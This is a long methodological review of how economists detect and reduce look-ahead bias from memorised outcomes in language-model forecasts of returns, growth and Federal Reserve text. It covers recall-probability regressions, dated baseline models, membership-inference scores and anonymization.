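rᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = αᵢ + λₜ + θ(U − D)ᵢ,ₜ₊₁ + uᵢ,ₜ₊₁

Here r is company i's next-day return in percentage points, αᵢ is a constant for each company, and λₜ is a constant for each date. With these constants, the regression compares companies on the same day, after allowing for each company's average return. If the model recalls only that the whole market fell on some date, the date constant absorbs this. The regression therefore measures memory of individual companies. This works for headlines but wouldn't work for Federal Reserve statements, because each date has only one outcome.

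Across the 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, θ was 0.264 (t = 3.53). It was 0.306 in the half of the sample with higher LAP (t = 3.59) and −0.159 in the other half (t = −0.33). Since the query contained no news, the positive result is good evidence that the model had learned something about the outcomes. U − D barely varies in the low-LAP half, so the estimate there is too imprecise to rule out a slope as large as the one in the high-LAP half.

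The memories are also much less accurate than the Kodak example suggests. If shares move about 2% a day on average, θ would be about 2 for a model whose fully confident answers were always right. A θ of 0.306 corresponds to fully confident answers that are right only about 58% of the time.

### Testing whether memory strengthens the signal

The second step is the detection regression, which adds the text signal S and lets its slope change with LAP:

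rᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = αᵢ + λₜ + φSᵢ,ₜ + ηLAPᵢ,ₜ₊₁ + δ(Sᵢ,ₜ × LAPᵢ,ₜ₊₁) + uᵢ,ₜ₊₁

The signal's slope is φ when LAP is 0 and φ + δ when LAP is 1. A positive δ means that the labels predict returns better when the model is more likely to recall the outcome. Gao and colleagues ran the same test on 106,994 earnings-call observations from 2006 to 2020. For these calls, the model scored planned investment from −1 to 1, and the outcome was capital spending two quarters later, as a percentage of assets.

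| Llama-3.3-70B | Headlines and next-day returns | Earnings calls and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Average LAP | 0.414 | 0.028 |
| Signal's slope, without LAP in the regression | 0.209 | 0.547 |
| Slope at LAP = 0 | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| Slope at LAP = 1 | 0.303 | 1.046 |
| t-statistic for δ | 3.64 | 2.01 |
| Signal's slope after the cutoff | 0.436 | 0.230 |
| t-statistic for δ after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

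For headlines, the slope on the labels more than doubles as LAP rises from 0 to 1. The earnings-call result is only just significant. Gao and colleagues also checked whether LAP merely reflects general confidence, by controlling for the probability the model gave its own label in the forecast prompt. Labels with higher confidence predicted better, but δ hardly changed in either application.

They report that raising LAP by one standard deviation increases the slope by about 32% of its overall size for headlines and 12% for earnings calls. The second figure can mislead, because LAP is close to zero for most calls. Multiplying δ by the average LAP estimates memory's average contribution, which is 0.067 points for headlines, again about 32% of the overall slope, but only 0.014 points for earnings calls, or less than 3%. Even if the whole interaction is contamination, it explains little of the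 earnings-call signal's ability to predict investment.

This also shows that the before-and-after check would greatly overstate the effect of memory for earnings calls. The slope fell from 0.547 to 0.230 after the cutoff, but removing memory should have lowered it only to 0.534. Part of the difference arises because investment was lower and less variable in the later sample. The later regression also uses a constant for each industry instead of each company.

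A few extreme returns could also influence the main result. The standard deviation of returns in the sample is 4.3 percentage points. If the sample includes Kodak's 318% jump untrimmed, that one observation makes up about 6% of all the variation in returns. Repeating the regression without the largest moves would be sensible, although the model may also remember those outcomes best.

### What the proposition requires

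Gao and colleagues prove that δ is zero if the model makes no use of its memory, and positive if it makes partial use of it. The proof needs these conditions, all after allowing for the controls in the regression:

- LAP is unrelated to the best honest forecast.
- LAP is unrelated to the surprise in the outcome, and surprises are equally variable at every level of LAP.
- The surprise averages zero, whatever the honest forecast and LAP are.
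- The model never passes its memory on completely, so γ is below 1.
- The signal's slope never falls as LAP rises, and it rises somewhere.

They treat LAP as a direct measure of memory strength L, though the argument also works if L merely rises with LAP. The slope at a LAP of a is then

β(a) = (σ_μ² + γaσ_ε²) / (σ_μ² + γ²a²σ_ε²)

where σ_μ² is the variance of the honest forecast and σ_ε² is the variance of the surprise. If γ is zero, the slope is 1 at every level of LAP. In the earlier example, these variances were 1 and 99. With γ = 0.05, the slope rises from 1 at a LAP of 0 to 4.8 at a LAP of 1, so the test works as intended.

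With γ = 0.5, the slope reaches 4.8 at a LAP of only 0.1, then falls to 3.6 at a LAP of 0.5 and 2.0 at a LAP of 1. It falls back towards 1 because the forecast starts to resemble the outcome. The last condition fails, and δ could be zero or negative even though the leak is ten times as strong.

*Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the model reproduces some outcomes perfectly from memory and forecasts the rest without remembering their outcomes. The slope is then 1 in both groups and δ is zero. The slides responded to an earlier version of the proposition, which treated a positive δ and contamination as equivalent. The later version excludes perfect transmission and describes a one-sided test, in which a positive δ can indicate contamination but a δ of zero doesn't rule it out. Gao and colleagues recommend estimating the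 slope separately in several LAP ranges, which would reveal a rise followed by a fall. Even then, the test can't measure what fraction of the remembered surprises enters the forecasts.

### Memory or prominence?

δ could be positive even if the model used no memory, because models remember heavily covered companies and dramatic days best. Average LAP for headlines peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when share prices also moved much more than usual, so a correct label went with a larger return whether or not the model used memory. If returns on high-LAP days were about 2.1 times as large as on low-LAP days, labels made without memory could produce slopes of 0.141 and 0.303. Headlines about heavily covered events may also be clearer, and so easier to label correctly. But prominence could also lower δ, since prices react quickly to news about famous companies, leaving less of the move for the next day.

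The date constants don't solve this, because they remove each day's average return but the regression still assumes that a label's slope depends only on LAP. An economist can relax that assumption by also letting the slope vary with the year, the company's size and its recent volatility, or by dividing returns by recent volatility. If δ then disappears, prominence was probably responsible. The presentation by He recommends a similar correction, which first removes the part of LAP that such variables predict.

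Gao and colleagues rely mainly on a placebo test with data from after the cutoff. LAP falls to almost zero there, never exceeding 0.0001 in 7,806 recall queries about 2024, and δ is no longer significant. They argue that an effect of prominence would have survived at least partly. But LAP varies so little after the cutoff that the test would have found nothing whether the earlier result came from memory or prominence. The standard deviation of LAP for headlines is about 0.000006, so even if δ had stayed at 0.162, a one-standard-deviation change in LAP would have altered the slope by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

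The collapse in LAP is good evidence that it depends on what the model learned in training, but the collapse begins well before the stated cutoff of December 2023. The slides for *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* give average LAP for headlines as 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023. Recall of daily returns had almost vanished during a year that the training text was supposed to cover. The decline also means that high-LAP and low-LAP observations come disproportionately from different years, which is another reason to let the slope vary by year.

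The post-cutoff slope is a more serious difficulty. If a LAP of zero gives the model's performance without memory, the slope in 2024 should have been about 0.141, but it was 0.436. The gap of 0.295 is larger than δ, which shows that the slope can change by more than the supposed effect of memory for reasons unrelated to memory. The earlier forecasts may still have been contaminated, but the estimate at LAP = 0 does not reliably predict how the signal will perform in real use.

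A more useful placebo would give each company its average LAP from before the cutoff and test whether that average predicts a steeper slope in 2024. The model can't remember the 2024 returns, so a steeper slope for high-LAP companies would suggest an effect of prominence. The presentation by He also proposes calculating LAP for the wrong date or the wrong company. If the wrong-date LAP for a famous company produces the same δ as the correct-date LAP, the result has little to do with memory of that day's return.

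Another of its proposals tests the forecast directly. The economist obtains one label from the full prompt and another with the company's identity hidden, then checks whether the difference follows the recalled direction:

S_full − S_hidden = a + λ(U − D) + κ[(U − D) × LAP] + error

Positive coefficients would mean that naming the company moves the label towards what the model recalls. For Kodak, both labels would probably be "good", so the difference would be zero and the case would provide no evidence of contamination, despite its LAP of almost 1. The regression doesn't use returns, so volatile markets can't create a false result by making returns larger. A general bias towards some companies could still affect both labels and recalled directions, which is why the proposal includes constants for companies and dates. The forecast prompt may also trigger memories that the recall query misses,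 and this test would detect only those that agree with the recalled direction.

### When the memory is wrong

Models also misremember, which the contamination equation leaves out. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They first tested recall on 1,300 questions whose answers came between January 2023 and January 2025, then collected forecasts for 1,350 questions that were still open. For each open question, they found the ten most similar past questions and compared the model's recall of those with its forecast.

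Forecasts were worst when the model had recalled the wrong outcomes for similar past questions. Its forecast loss would be about 0.20 higher if it had recalled the wrong outcome for all ten similar questions than if it had recalled all ten outcomes correctly but with some false details. Remembering none of the ten outcomes was associated with an increase of only about 0.07. Recalling everything correctly was not clearly better than recalling the outcome with false details. In related tests of overall recall, the relationship between recall and forecast loss disappeared when Bhaskara and colleagues substituted unrelated past questions.

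This evidence applies only indirectly to backtests because the forecasts concern new events. The open questions had no known answers, so the loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the betting market's probability, not the actual outcome. Bhaskara and colleagues also caution that recall and forecasting could both depend on how well the training text covers a subject. Still, the result suggests that a false memory may do more harm than no memory.

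False memories make a δ near zero even harder to interpret. LAP is high for both correct and false memories, and the rough figure of 58% suggests that Llama-3.3-70B has many false ones. If correct memories improve some labels and false ones worsen others, the effects can cancel out in the detection regression. Comparing labels with and without the company's identity could still reveal the influence of memory, since a label can move towards the remembered direction whether or not the memory is correct.

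## Choosing the right baseline: models that cannot know the outcome

The recall query in the LAP test lets a model answer "unknown". Many simpler tests force a choice between two answers, so a model will sometimes be right about outcomes it never saw. Economists usually treat any accuracy above chance as memory, but a model without memory can also beat chance, because its guesses and the outcomes can both vary with the decade or the season.

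Arunkumar and colleagues measured how accurate such guesses can be. They asked a range of models about US economic growth and interest-rate decisions since 2000, using as the baseline models whose training ended before the outcomes. They then ran most of the same models on Federal Reserve documents to see whether memory of the outcomes made real-time forecasts more accurate.

### How a model can beat chance without remembering anything

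They measured success with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen quarter with strong growth a higher score than a randomly chosen quarter with weak growth, with ties counting as half. For example, if a model gives three strong quarters a probability of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 of being strong, and two weak quarters 0.7 and 0.3, the strong quarter has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0.5.

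A test might include 20 quarters from a boom, 16 of them strong, and 20 from a slow period, 8 of them strong. A model with no information about any of these quarters happens to associate the boom years with growth, so it gives all the boom quarters one score and all the slow quarters a lower one. Of the 24 × 16 = 384 pairs of a strong and a weak quarter, the strong quarter scores higher in 192 and ties in 160, so the AUC is (192 + 80)/384, or 0.71. If the model had happened to score the slow quarters higher instead, its AUC would have been 0.29, again without any memory of a particular quarter.

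### The models and the date-only questions

The main baseline uses ChronoGPT, a series of small models with about 1.55 billion parameters each. There is one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text up to December 31 of that year. Each question goes to the version from the previous year, so a question about 2008 goes to the version whose training text ends in 2007. Arunkumar and colleagues call this arrangement the gated reader. Its training text can't include the outcomes, but it also lacks up to a year of background that a forecaster would have had.

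The study also used four ChronoGPT versions without switching, with cutoffs in 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2024. Each could have learned outcomes up to its cutoff but none after it. A second dated series, DatedGPT, answered the same questions. The models suspected of look-ahead contamination were seven open models released in 2024, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two of OLMo-2, and Mistral-7B. These are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may well have memorized more.

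The growth question gives only a quarter, one of the 100 from 2000 to 2024, and asks whether the first official estimate put real GDP growth above or below 2% at an annual rate. The interest-rate question gives one of 74 dates on which the Federal Reserve's committee changed its target and asks whether the committee raised or lowered the target. A second baseline is a persistence rule that uses only information public before the year in question.

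Strong quarters tend to come in runs, so 100 quarters provide far fewer than 100 independent observations. To account for this, the researchers resampled whole calendar years when they computed their 95% intervals.

### What the models remember about growth

| Model | AUC, 2000–2024 | AUC, 2012–2024 | Lead over gated reader, 2000–2024 | Lead over ChronoGPT-2024, 2000–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence rule | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.04 | Not reported |
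| Gated reader | 0.48 | 0.53 | – | −0.15 |
| ChronoGPT, ends 2011 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.32) | 0.00 |
| ChronoGPT, ends 2024 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 (−0.03 to 0.34) | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.17 (0.00 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.14 to 0.16) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.24) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.47) | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
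| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.30 (0.15 to 0.45) | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.27) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.41) | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.35 (0.20 to 0.50) | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.32) |

Six of the seven modern models beat the gated reader even after a correction for the seven comparisons. But the ChronoGPT version whose training data ends in 2011 scored 0.64, which would also have looked like memory if compared with chance.

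The figure of 0.64 may partly reflect memory, because that version could have learned the outcomes of 47 of the 100 quarters. Questions about outcomes released after each version's cutoff give cleaner evidence. The 2011 version scored 0.59 on 53 such quarters, the 2015 version 0.66 on 37, and the 2019 version 0.70 on 21. A DatedGPT version that ends in 2020 scored 0.33 on 17. The small samples explain part of this spread, but the scores also show that a model that cannot remember the outcomes can score well above or below 0.5.

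The gated reader may be too easy to beat as a baseline. It switches to a new version every January, and one version may be more biased towards "above" than the next for reasons unrelated to growth. Those differences distort the ranking of quarters from different years and could pull the AUC towards 0.5. Using the 2011 version throughout avoids this problem, and that version also contains no information about 2012–2024. Its AUC on those years was 0.60, which is better than Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.08 to 0.17 below the other six modern models. With about 50 quarters, the margin of error on such gaps would be large.

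Memory is still the most likely explanation for the larger models' scores. Their size might help them guess, but a date alone gives them little to reason from. An economist who runs this kind of test should compare the suspect model with several models that cannot know the outcome, using the same questions, and give most weight to the comparison with the strongest of them.

The comparison with ChronoGPT-2024 is less clear. Its training data also extended past nearly all the outcomes, so comparing against it separates the effect of having seen them from the effect of being a larger, newer model. Four of the seven modern models led it by a margin whose interval excluded zero, but none of the leads remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The modern models may remember more than the small one, or the sample may be too small to tell.

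If the fixed versions remember outcomes, each should do better on those from before its cutoff than on later ones. For the five versions with enough outcomes from both periods, the difference in AUC ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and every interval included zero. The two groups of quarters also come from different eras, which could itself affect the AUC. Comparing neighboring versions on the same quarters avoids that problem but leaves only 16 to 20 quarters per comparison, with intervals at least 0.61 wide. These data are therefore not enough to determine whether the small models remember anything.

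### Years, quarters and the word "first"

A model might also score well because growth tends to differ between seasons. Arunkumar and colleagues checked this by comparing quarters within the same year. The ChronoGPT versions ending in 2015, 2019 and 2024 scored 0.70, 0.73 and 0.72, better than any of the modern models. After the researchers removed each model's average answer for "first", "second", "third" and "fourth" quarters, these scores fell to 0.52, 0.61 and 0.53, so most of the apparent knowledge had come from the words for the quarters.

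They then compared each quarter only with the same quarter in other years. The modern models still scored 0.70 to 0.82, so they do seem to carry information about which years were strong. When quarters were compared within the same year, after the adjustment for quarter words, the models scored only 0.53 to 0.62, and none of these results was statistically significant. Few years contain both strong and weak quarters, so this test had little chance of detecting memory of individual quarters.

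### Why the interest-rate question fails

On the interest-rate question, the modern models scored between 0.64 and 0.95, with Qwen2.5-14B the highest. The gated version of DatedGPT, which couldn't know the answers, scored 0.79 on its 31 questions, and the 2011 version of ChronoGPT scored 0.65 on the 31 rate changes after its cutoff. Qwen2.5-14B's score is therefore weaker evidence of recall than a comparison with chance would suggest.

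Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't work out how these models did it. Repeating the direction of the last change before the year began scores only 0.54. Luck may be part of the explanation. The Federal Reserve tends to move rates in long runs of increases or cuts, so the 31 changes form only a few separate episodes, and a model that happens to favor the right word in two or three of them will score well. Qwen2.5-14B probably does remember many of the decisions, but this question can't distinguish memory from a lucky prior, and the researchers rightly draw no conclusion from it.

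### Turning Federal Reserve documents into scores

To test whether this memory affects how the models process documents, the researchers collected 221 statements and 208 sets of minutes from February 2000 to January 2026 and gave every model the same excerpts. While cleaning the files, they found 28 copies of minutes stored under the dates of conference calls held 3 to 66 days before the minutes came out. Keeping these copies would have caused an ordinary look-ahead error that switching models could not fix.

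For each excerpt, the model answered questions about policy stance, inflation risk, growth risk, uncertainty and guidance on future interest rates. Each subject had three differently worded questions with the same two possible answers, such as whether policy was "more" or "less" restrictive than neutral. The raw score compares the probabilities of the two words:

δ = log p("more") − log p("less")

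Some models favor one word whatever the document contains. The researchers therefore subtracted the score that the same prompt produced with "N/A" in place of the document. Suppose a model finds "more" three times as likely as "less" for a real statement, but twice as likely for "N/A". The corrected ratio is 1.5, and the score falls from 1.10 to 0.41. Writing δ̃ for the corrected score, the final signal averages the three wordings on a scale from −1 to 1:

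signal = ⅓ Σ (2σ(δ̃) − 1), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

In the example, this wording contributes 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The researchers set the signal to zero if the three corrected scores didn't all have the same sign. This happened to the policy stance signal for 51% of documents with OLMo-2-7B and for none with Qwen2.5-3B.

### The forecasts and their look-ahead premium

The signals went into a nowcast, an estimate of growth in the current quarter made before the official figure appears. At the end of each month from 2012 to 2024, the researchers took the version available that day of eleven monthly indicators, such as payroll employment and industrial production. They filled in unpublished months from each indicator's past changes and condensed the indicators relevant to growth into three summary factors. A regression then combined these factors with the five signals from the latest Federal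 Reserve document.

This gave 150 forecasts covering 50 quarters, without the second and third quarters of 2020. The researchers scored each against the first release, using the root of the average squared error (RMSE). The look-ahead premium is the percentage by which a model's signals reduce this error compared with the gated reader's:

premium = 100 × (1 − RMSE of the model / RMSE of the gated reader)

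| Source of the text signals | RMSE for GDP growth | Premium | Premium without 2021 | Premium without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 1.913 | – | – | – |
| Gated reader | 1.962 | – | – | – |
| ChronoGPT, ends 2011 | 1.951 | 0.6% | −4.1% | 4.9% |
| ChronoGPT, ends 2024 | 1.895 | 3.4% | −0.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.895 | 3.4% | −0.3% | 6.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.914 | 2.4% | −1.2% | 4.4% |

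For the seven modern models and ChronoGPT-2024, the premiums on GDP ranged from −0.9% to 3.4%, and every interval included zero. The premiums also depended heavily on single years, and without 2021 all eight were negative. The gated reader's signals were poor that year, which made every competitor look better. The drop isn't evidence that the models had memorized the 2021 rebound, because the 2011 version of ChronoGPT, which has no training data from 2021, loses its premium in the same way.

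Arbitrary design choices had effects of a similar size. Applying the "N/A" correction and the agreement rule lowered the gated reader's accuracy by 2.3%. ChronoGPT-2024's GDP premium ranged from −1.9% to 4.9% across six ways of building the forecasting regression.

Inflation forecasts showed no benefit from memory either. Premiums ranged from −4.2% to 0.9%. Forecasts using signals from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were worse than those using the gated reader's signals, though not significantly so after correction. Mistral-7B scored best on the growth question.

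### Why this does not show that the forecasts were clean

A failure to find a premium means little if the test would probably have missed one. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest true premium that their test would detect 80% of the time. This depends on the standard error, which measures how much the estimated premium would vary from sample to sample:

smallest detectable premium ≈ (2.23 + 0.88) × standard error

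The first number is the threshold for significance at the 5% level in their test, and the second is the extra margin needed to clear it 80% of the time. For GDP, the smallest detectable premium was between 8.8% and 13.1%, depending on the model, so the standard errors must have been roughly 3 to 4 percentage points.

If memory really reduced a model's forecast error by 5% and the standard error was 3.5 points, the estimate would have to exceed 7.8% to be significant. That would happen only about one time in five, so the test would usually miss a real and fairly large effect. Even in the most favorable case, detecting a premium of 3.4% would take roughly seven times as many quarters.

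A leak that reduces forecast error only slightly can still matter a great deal in other measures. The 1% leak in the earlier example made a regression result significant but reduced the RMSE by only about 1.5%, so a comparison of forecast errors like this one would probably miss it.

The forecasting model was another weakness. Without text, its error on GDP (1.913) was no lower than that of a running average of past growth (1.890), so a text signal had little forecasting skill to add to. On inflation, its error was much lower than the running average's, at 1.148 against 2.406. The modern models also differ from the gated reader in size, so a premium could reflect better reading, or worse reading could hide the effect of memory. The growth question shows that the models contain later knowledge, but the forecasts don't establish how much of it reaches the signals.

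### Membership scores

Another common check is a membership score, like the one in the first draft of the LAP test. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced the method behind that score, Min-K%. It averages the log-probabilities of the tokens that surprise the model most, usually the least likely 20%:

Min-K% = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

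The sum covers only those E tokens. In a ten-token sentence with 20% selected, E is 2. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.9. If they have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20, the score is −2.0, and under this method, that higher score would be a sign that the model trained on the sentence.

A rare word can be more surprising in some places than in others, because the model sometimes spreads its predictions across many possible next words. Min-K%++, the successor to Min-K%, adjusts for this. As *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) explains, it takes each token's log-probability, subtracts the mean log-probability under the model's predictions at that point, and divides by the standard deviation.

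Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on the WikiMIA benchmark, where it reached an average AUC of 0.72. The texts that models had presumably trained on were Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, and the unseen texts were about events from 2023 or later. A method could therefore succeed by telling old articles from new ones.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed the difference in dates between seen and unseen text. They used models trained on the Pile, whose developers had set aside a random portion for testing. When the seen and unseen Wikipedia articles came from the same period, Min-K% scored 0.52 for the largest model. When they replaced the unseen articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, the score rose to 0.72. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the original unseen articles also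 appeared in the Pile, compared with 13.9% for the later ones. The later articles are harder to predict because their language and subjects are new.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested this even more directly by replacing the "seen" articles with old Wikipedia text that the model had never trained on. Min-K% still separated the old text from newer articles with an AUC of about 0.7, which can't have come from detecting training because neither group was in the training text.

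A baseline can even work without the language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, used only the dates mentioned in each WikiMIA text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this identified 52.3% of the "seen" texts, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership score. A classifier that counted words identified 94.7%.

Matching texts by date doesn't always solve the problem. According to *SoK* (2024), two groups of old books had similar publication years, but a simple word classifier could still tell them apart, partly from changes in standard phrases such as "This ebook was transcribed".

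Newer scores have the same problem. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that adjusts for how uncertain the model is about each next token. It averages 0.70 on WikiMIA, compared with 0.68 for both Min-K% and Min-K%++, and 0.63 against 0.59 on a similar benchmark built from Stack Exchange posts. Both benchmarks separate seen from unseen texts by date, so part of the improvement could come from recognizing old text better.

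Historical documents in a backtest also come from different periods, which makes the problem hard to avoid. When Arunkumar and colleagues applied the scores to Federal Reserve documents, the simplest one, the average log-probability, usually rated documents from before a ChronoGPT version's cutoff as less familiar than later ones, with AUCs from 0.16 to 0.49. The later documents could not have been in the model's training data, but they are apparently easier to predict because the Federal Reserve's language has changed over the decades.

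### Searching the training text itself

OLMo-2's developers published its pretraining text, so the researchers could check directly whether it contained the documents. The Federal Reserve repeats whole sentences from one statement to the next, which would make a plain search misleading, so they searched for up to three 14-word passages per excerpt that appeared in no earlier committee document. Such passages existed in 416 documents. The researchers found 68% of those released up to 2021 and none of those released from 2023 onwards. The latest document they found was the statement of November 2, 2022.

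They then checked Min-K% against these results. For OLMo-2-7B, it separated the documents they had found in the training text from those they hadn't with an AUC of 0.77. But the training text contained almost all the statements up to 2022 (183 of 189) and far fewer of the minutes (69 of 183), and Min-K% was even better at separating statements from minutes, with an AUC of 0.83. Among documents of the same type and year, its AUC for presence in the training text was 0.54, which was not distinguishable from chance.

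An exact search can also miss a passage that appears in a slightly different form, or match a newspaper that quoted the statement. A backtest should not start in November 2022 just because the last match came about a year before the model's stated cutoff of December 2023. The training text could contain other reports on the 2023 economy even if it contains no committee documents from that year.

As with the Zoom transcript, finding the document in the training text doesn't establish look-ahead contamination. If the training text is available, an economist should also search it for reports of the outcome, such as the next quarter's growth figure. A match would prove that the model had a chance to learn the outcome, but finding none would prove little, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

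### Filtering trading signals by membership score

In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to use membership scores to remove contaminated stock forecasts. They gave short prompts about 50 large US companies, on dates from 2019 to 2024, to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Their filter combined five scores, including Min-K% and Min-K%++, with the time between the prompt's date and the model's cutoff.

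The combined score separated pre-cutoff from post-cutoff prompts perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, but the membership scores added nothing to that result. Time to the cutoff achieved the same AUC on its own because it determines the label.

Roy and colleagues then held the date fixed and tested whether the scores could identify which models had that date in their training period. Two of the five raw scores reached an AUC of 0.99. For a date in 2022, however, newer models such as Qwen2.5 have the date in their training period and the older GPT-2 models don't, and Qwen2.5 also predicts almost any text better. The raw scores were therefore picking up differences between the models themselves. After the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale, the average AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

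For one model, TinyLlama, the score still appeared to detect memorization, with an AUC of 0.93 across the whole period. If memory were responsible, the score should also work close to the cutoff, where prompts on either side differ little except in whether the model could have trained on their dates. Within three months of the cutoff, the AUC was 0.38, so gradual changes over time explain the result better. A weakness of the study is that it treats every date before the cutoff as remembered, although nobody knows which prices the models learned. Its results are evidence against using the scores as a filter, but they don't show that the models had no memory of the prices.

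The first version of the study reported a large trading profit from the filter. Roy and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own, and had treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days. In the corrected results, a repaired version of the filter raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.22 to 0.37. They estimate that confirming a gain of that size would take about 862 trading days, but they had only 277. Dropping the weakest of the seven models, without using any membership score, gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.38.

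## Hiding names, dates and numbers from the model

An economist can't tell from membership scores which documents to drop. Another approach, anonymization, keeps every document but removes names, dates, numbers or other clues so that the model can't connect the text with what it has memorized. This requires few resources and works with any model, including the newest commercial ones. But models often recognize the text anyway, and some of the removed words may have helped them interpret it.

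### From a missing name to a rewritten text

The rows below use the Kodak headline to show how much levels of anonymization differ. The first row is the real headline, and the others are illustrations. Each row also hides everything hidden in the rows above it.

| Hidden from the model | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients |
| The firm's name | FIRM 1 Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients |
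| Products | FIRM 1 Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 PRODUCT 1 |
| Clues to the date | FIRM 1 Triples on Loan to Make PRODUCT 1 |
| Numbers | FIRM 1 Rises on Loan to Make PRODUCT 1 |
| Any other identifying wording | Company's Shares Climb After It Secures Funding for New Business |

Removing only the name would probably not hide the company, since few companies have tripled in value because of a loan to make Covid-19 drugs. The last version could describe hundreds of companies, but it no longer shows how large the rise was or why anyone was excited.

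For the early grades, economists often use named-entity recognition software, which finds names, dates and amounts in a text and replaces them with numbered placeholders. Wu and colleagues used the spaCy package, which even replaced the word "today". It would probably miss "Triples", which is a verb, so hiding price moves takes a separate rule. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) masked names, dates and every mention of a price move in company news.

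Some studies deliberately hide only part of the text. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) scores stock analysts' reports after masking the company and the analyst's target price but keeps the other forecasts and valuation ratios. It also repeats the scoring with only one of the two masks and with neither, which shows how much each mask affects the results.

Another option is to replace details with similar ones from a different document, as *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes. The Kodak headline might become "Polaroid Triples on Loan to Make Malaria Drug Ingredients". The text still reads naturally, but the model may draw on what it remembers about Polaroid.

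Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic (2025) developed the method in the last row, which they call entity neutering. One language model masks and rewrites the text until a second model can no longer identify the company. Wu and colleagues followed this procedure with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

1. The model replaces identifying terms with placeholders.
2. A second model guesses the company and the date. The text fails if the guessed name closely matches the real one or the guessed date is within seven days of the real one.
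3. If the text fails, the first model paraphrases it, for example by changing "SEC" to "the regulatory body".
4. The second model guesses again. If the text still fails, a new round begins with more aggressive masking. After three rounds, the last version stands.

The Universidad de Chile published an abstract of the neutering paper for a talk by Mullins. It reports a test on more than 500,000 financial news articles, in which ChatGPT and other models identified the companies in the neutered text no more often than chance. Among the articles that the models failed to identify, the original and neutered versions received the same sentiment label more than 90% of the time, and both sets of labels predicted returns about equally well. Another abstract, on co-author Manela's website, appears to be earlier and describes one million articles. The models couldn't recognize the company or the period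 in about 90% of them.

These figures exclude the articles that the models still recognized. Those probably include articles about the most famous events, such as Kodak's loan, where contamination is most likely. A meaningful leak is also still possible when 90% of labels agree, because even a 1% leak can multiply a weak signal's apparent success.

### The first test and the distraction effect

Glasserman and Lin (2023) were the first to test anonymization as a remedy, in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price, bought the stock after good news, sold it short after bad news, and held each position for about a day. They ignored trading costs because they only wanted to compare original headlines with anonymized ones.

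One study used 129,431 headlines about 6,723 companies, scraped from the web, and another 181,908 from Thomson Reuters, covering 678 large companies. A program searched each headline for the company's name and up to 20 related products or services, and replaced them with "Blahblahblah". This left some clues in place, as in a headline that lost "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but kept "Halo Infinite", the name of a Microsoft game.

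The table gives average daily returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The cutoff is GPT-3.5's stated one, September 2021.

| Headlines | Original | Anonymized | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped, before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Scraped, after the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
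| Thomson Reuters, after the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

The paper's text quotes 77.27 and 81.64 for Thomson Reuters before the cutoff, but those are the standard deviations of the returns.

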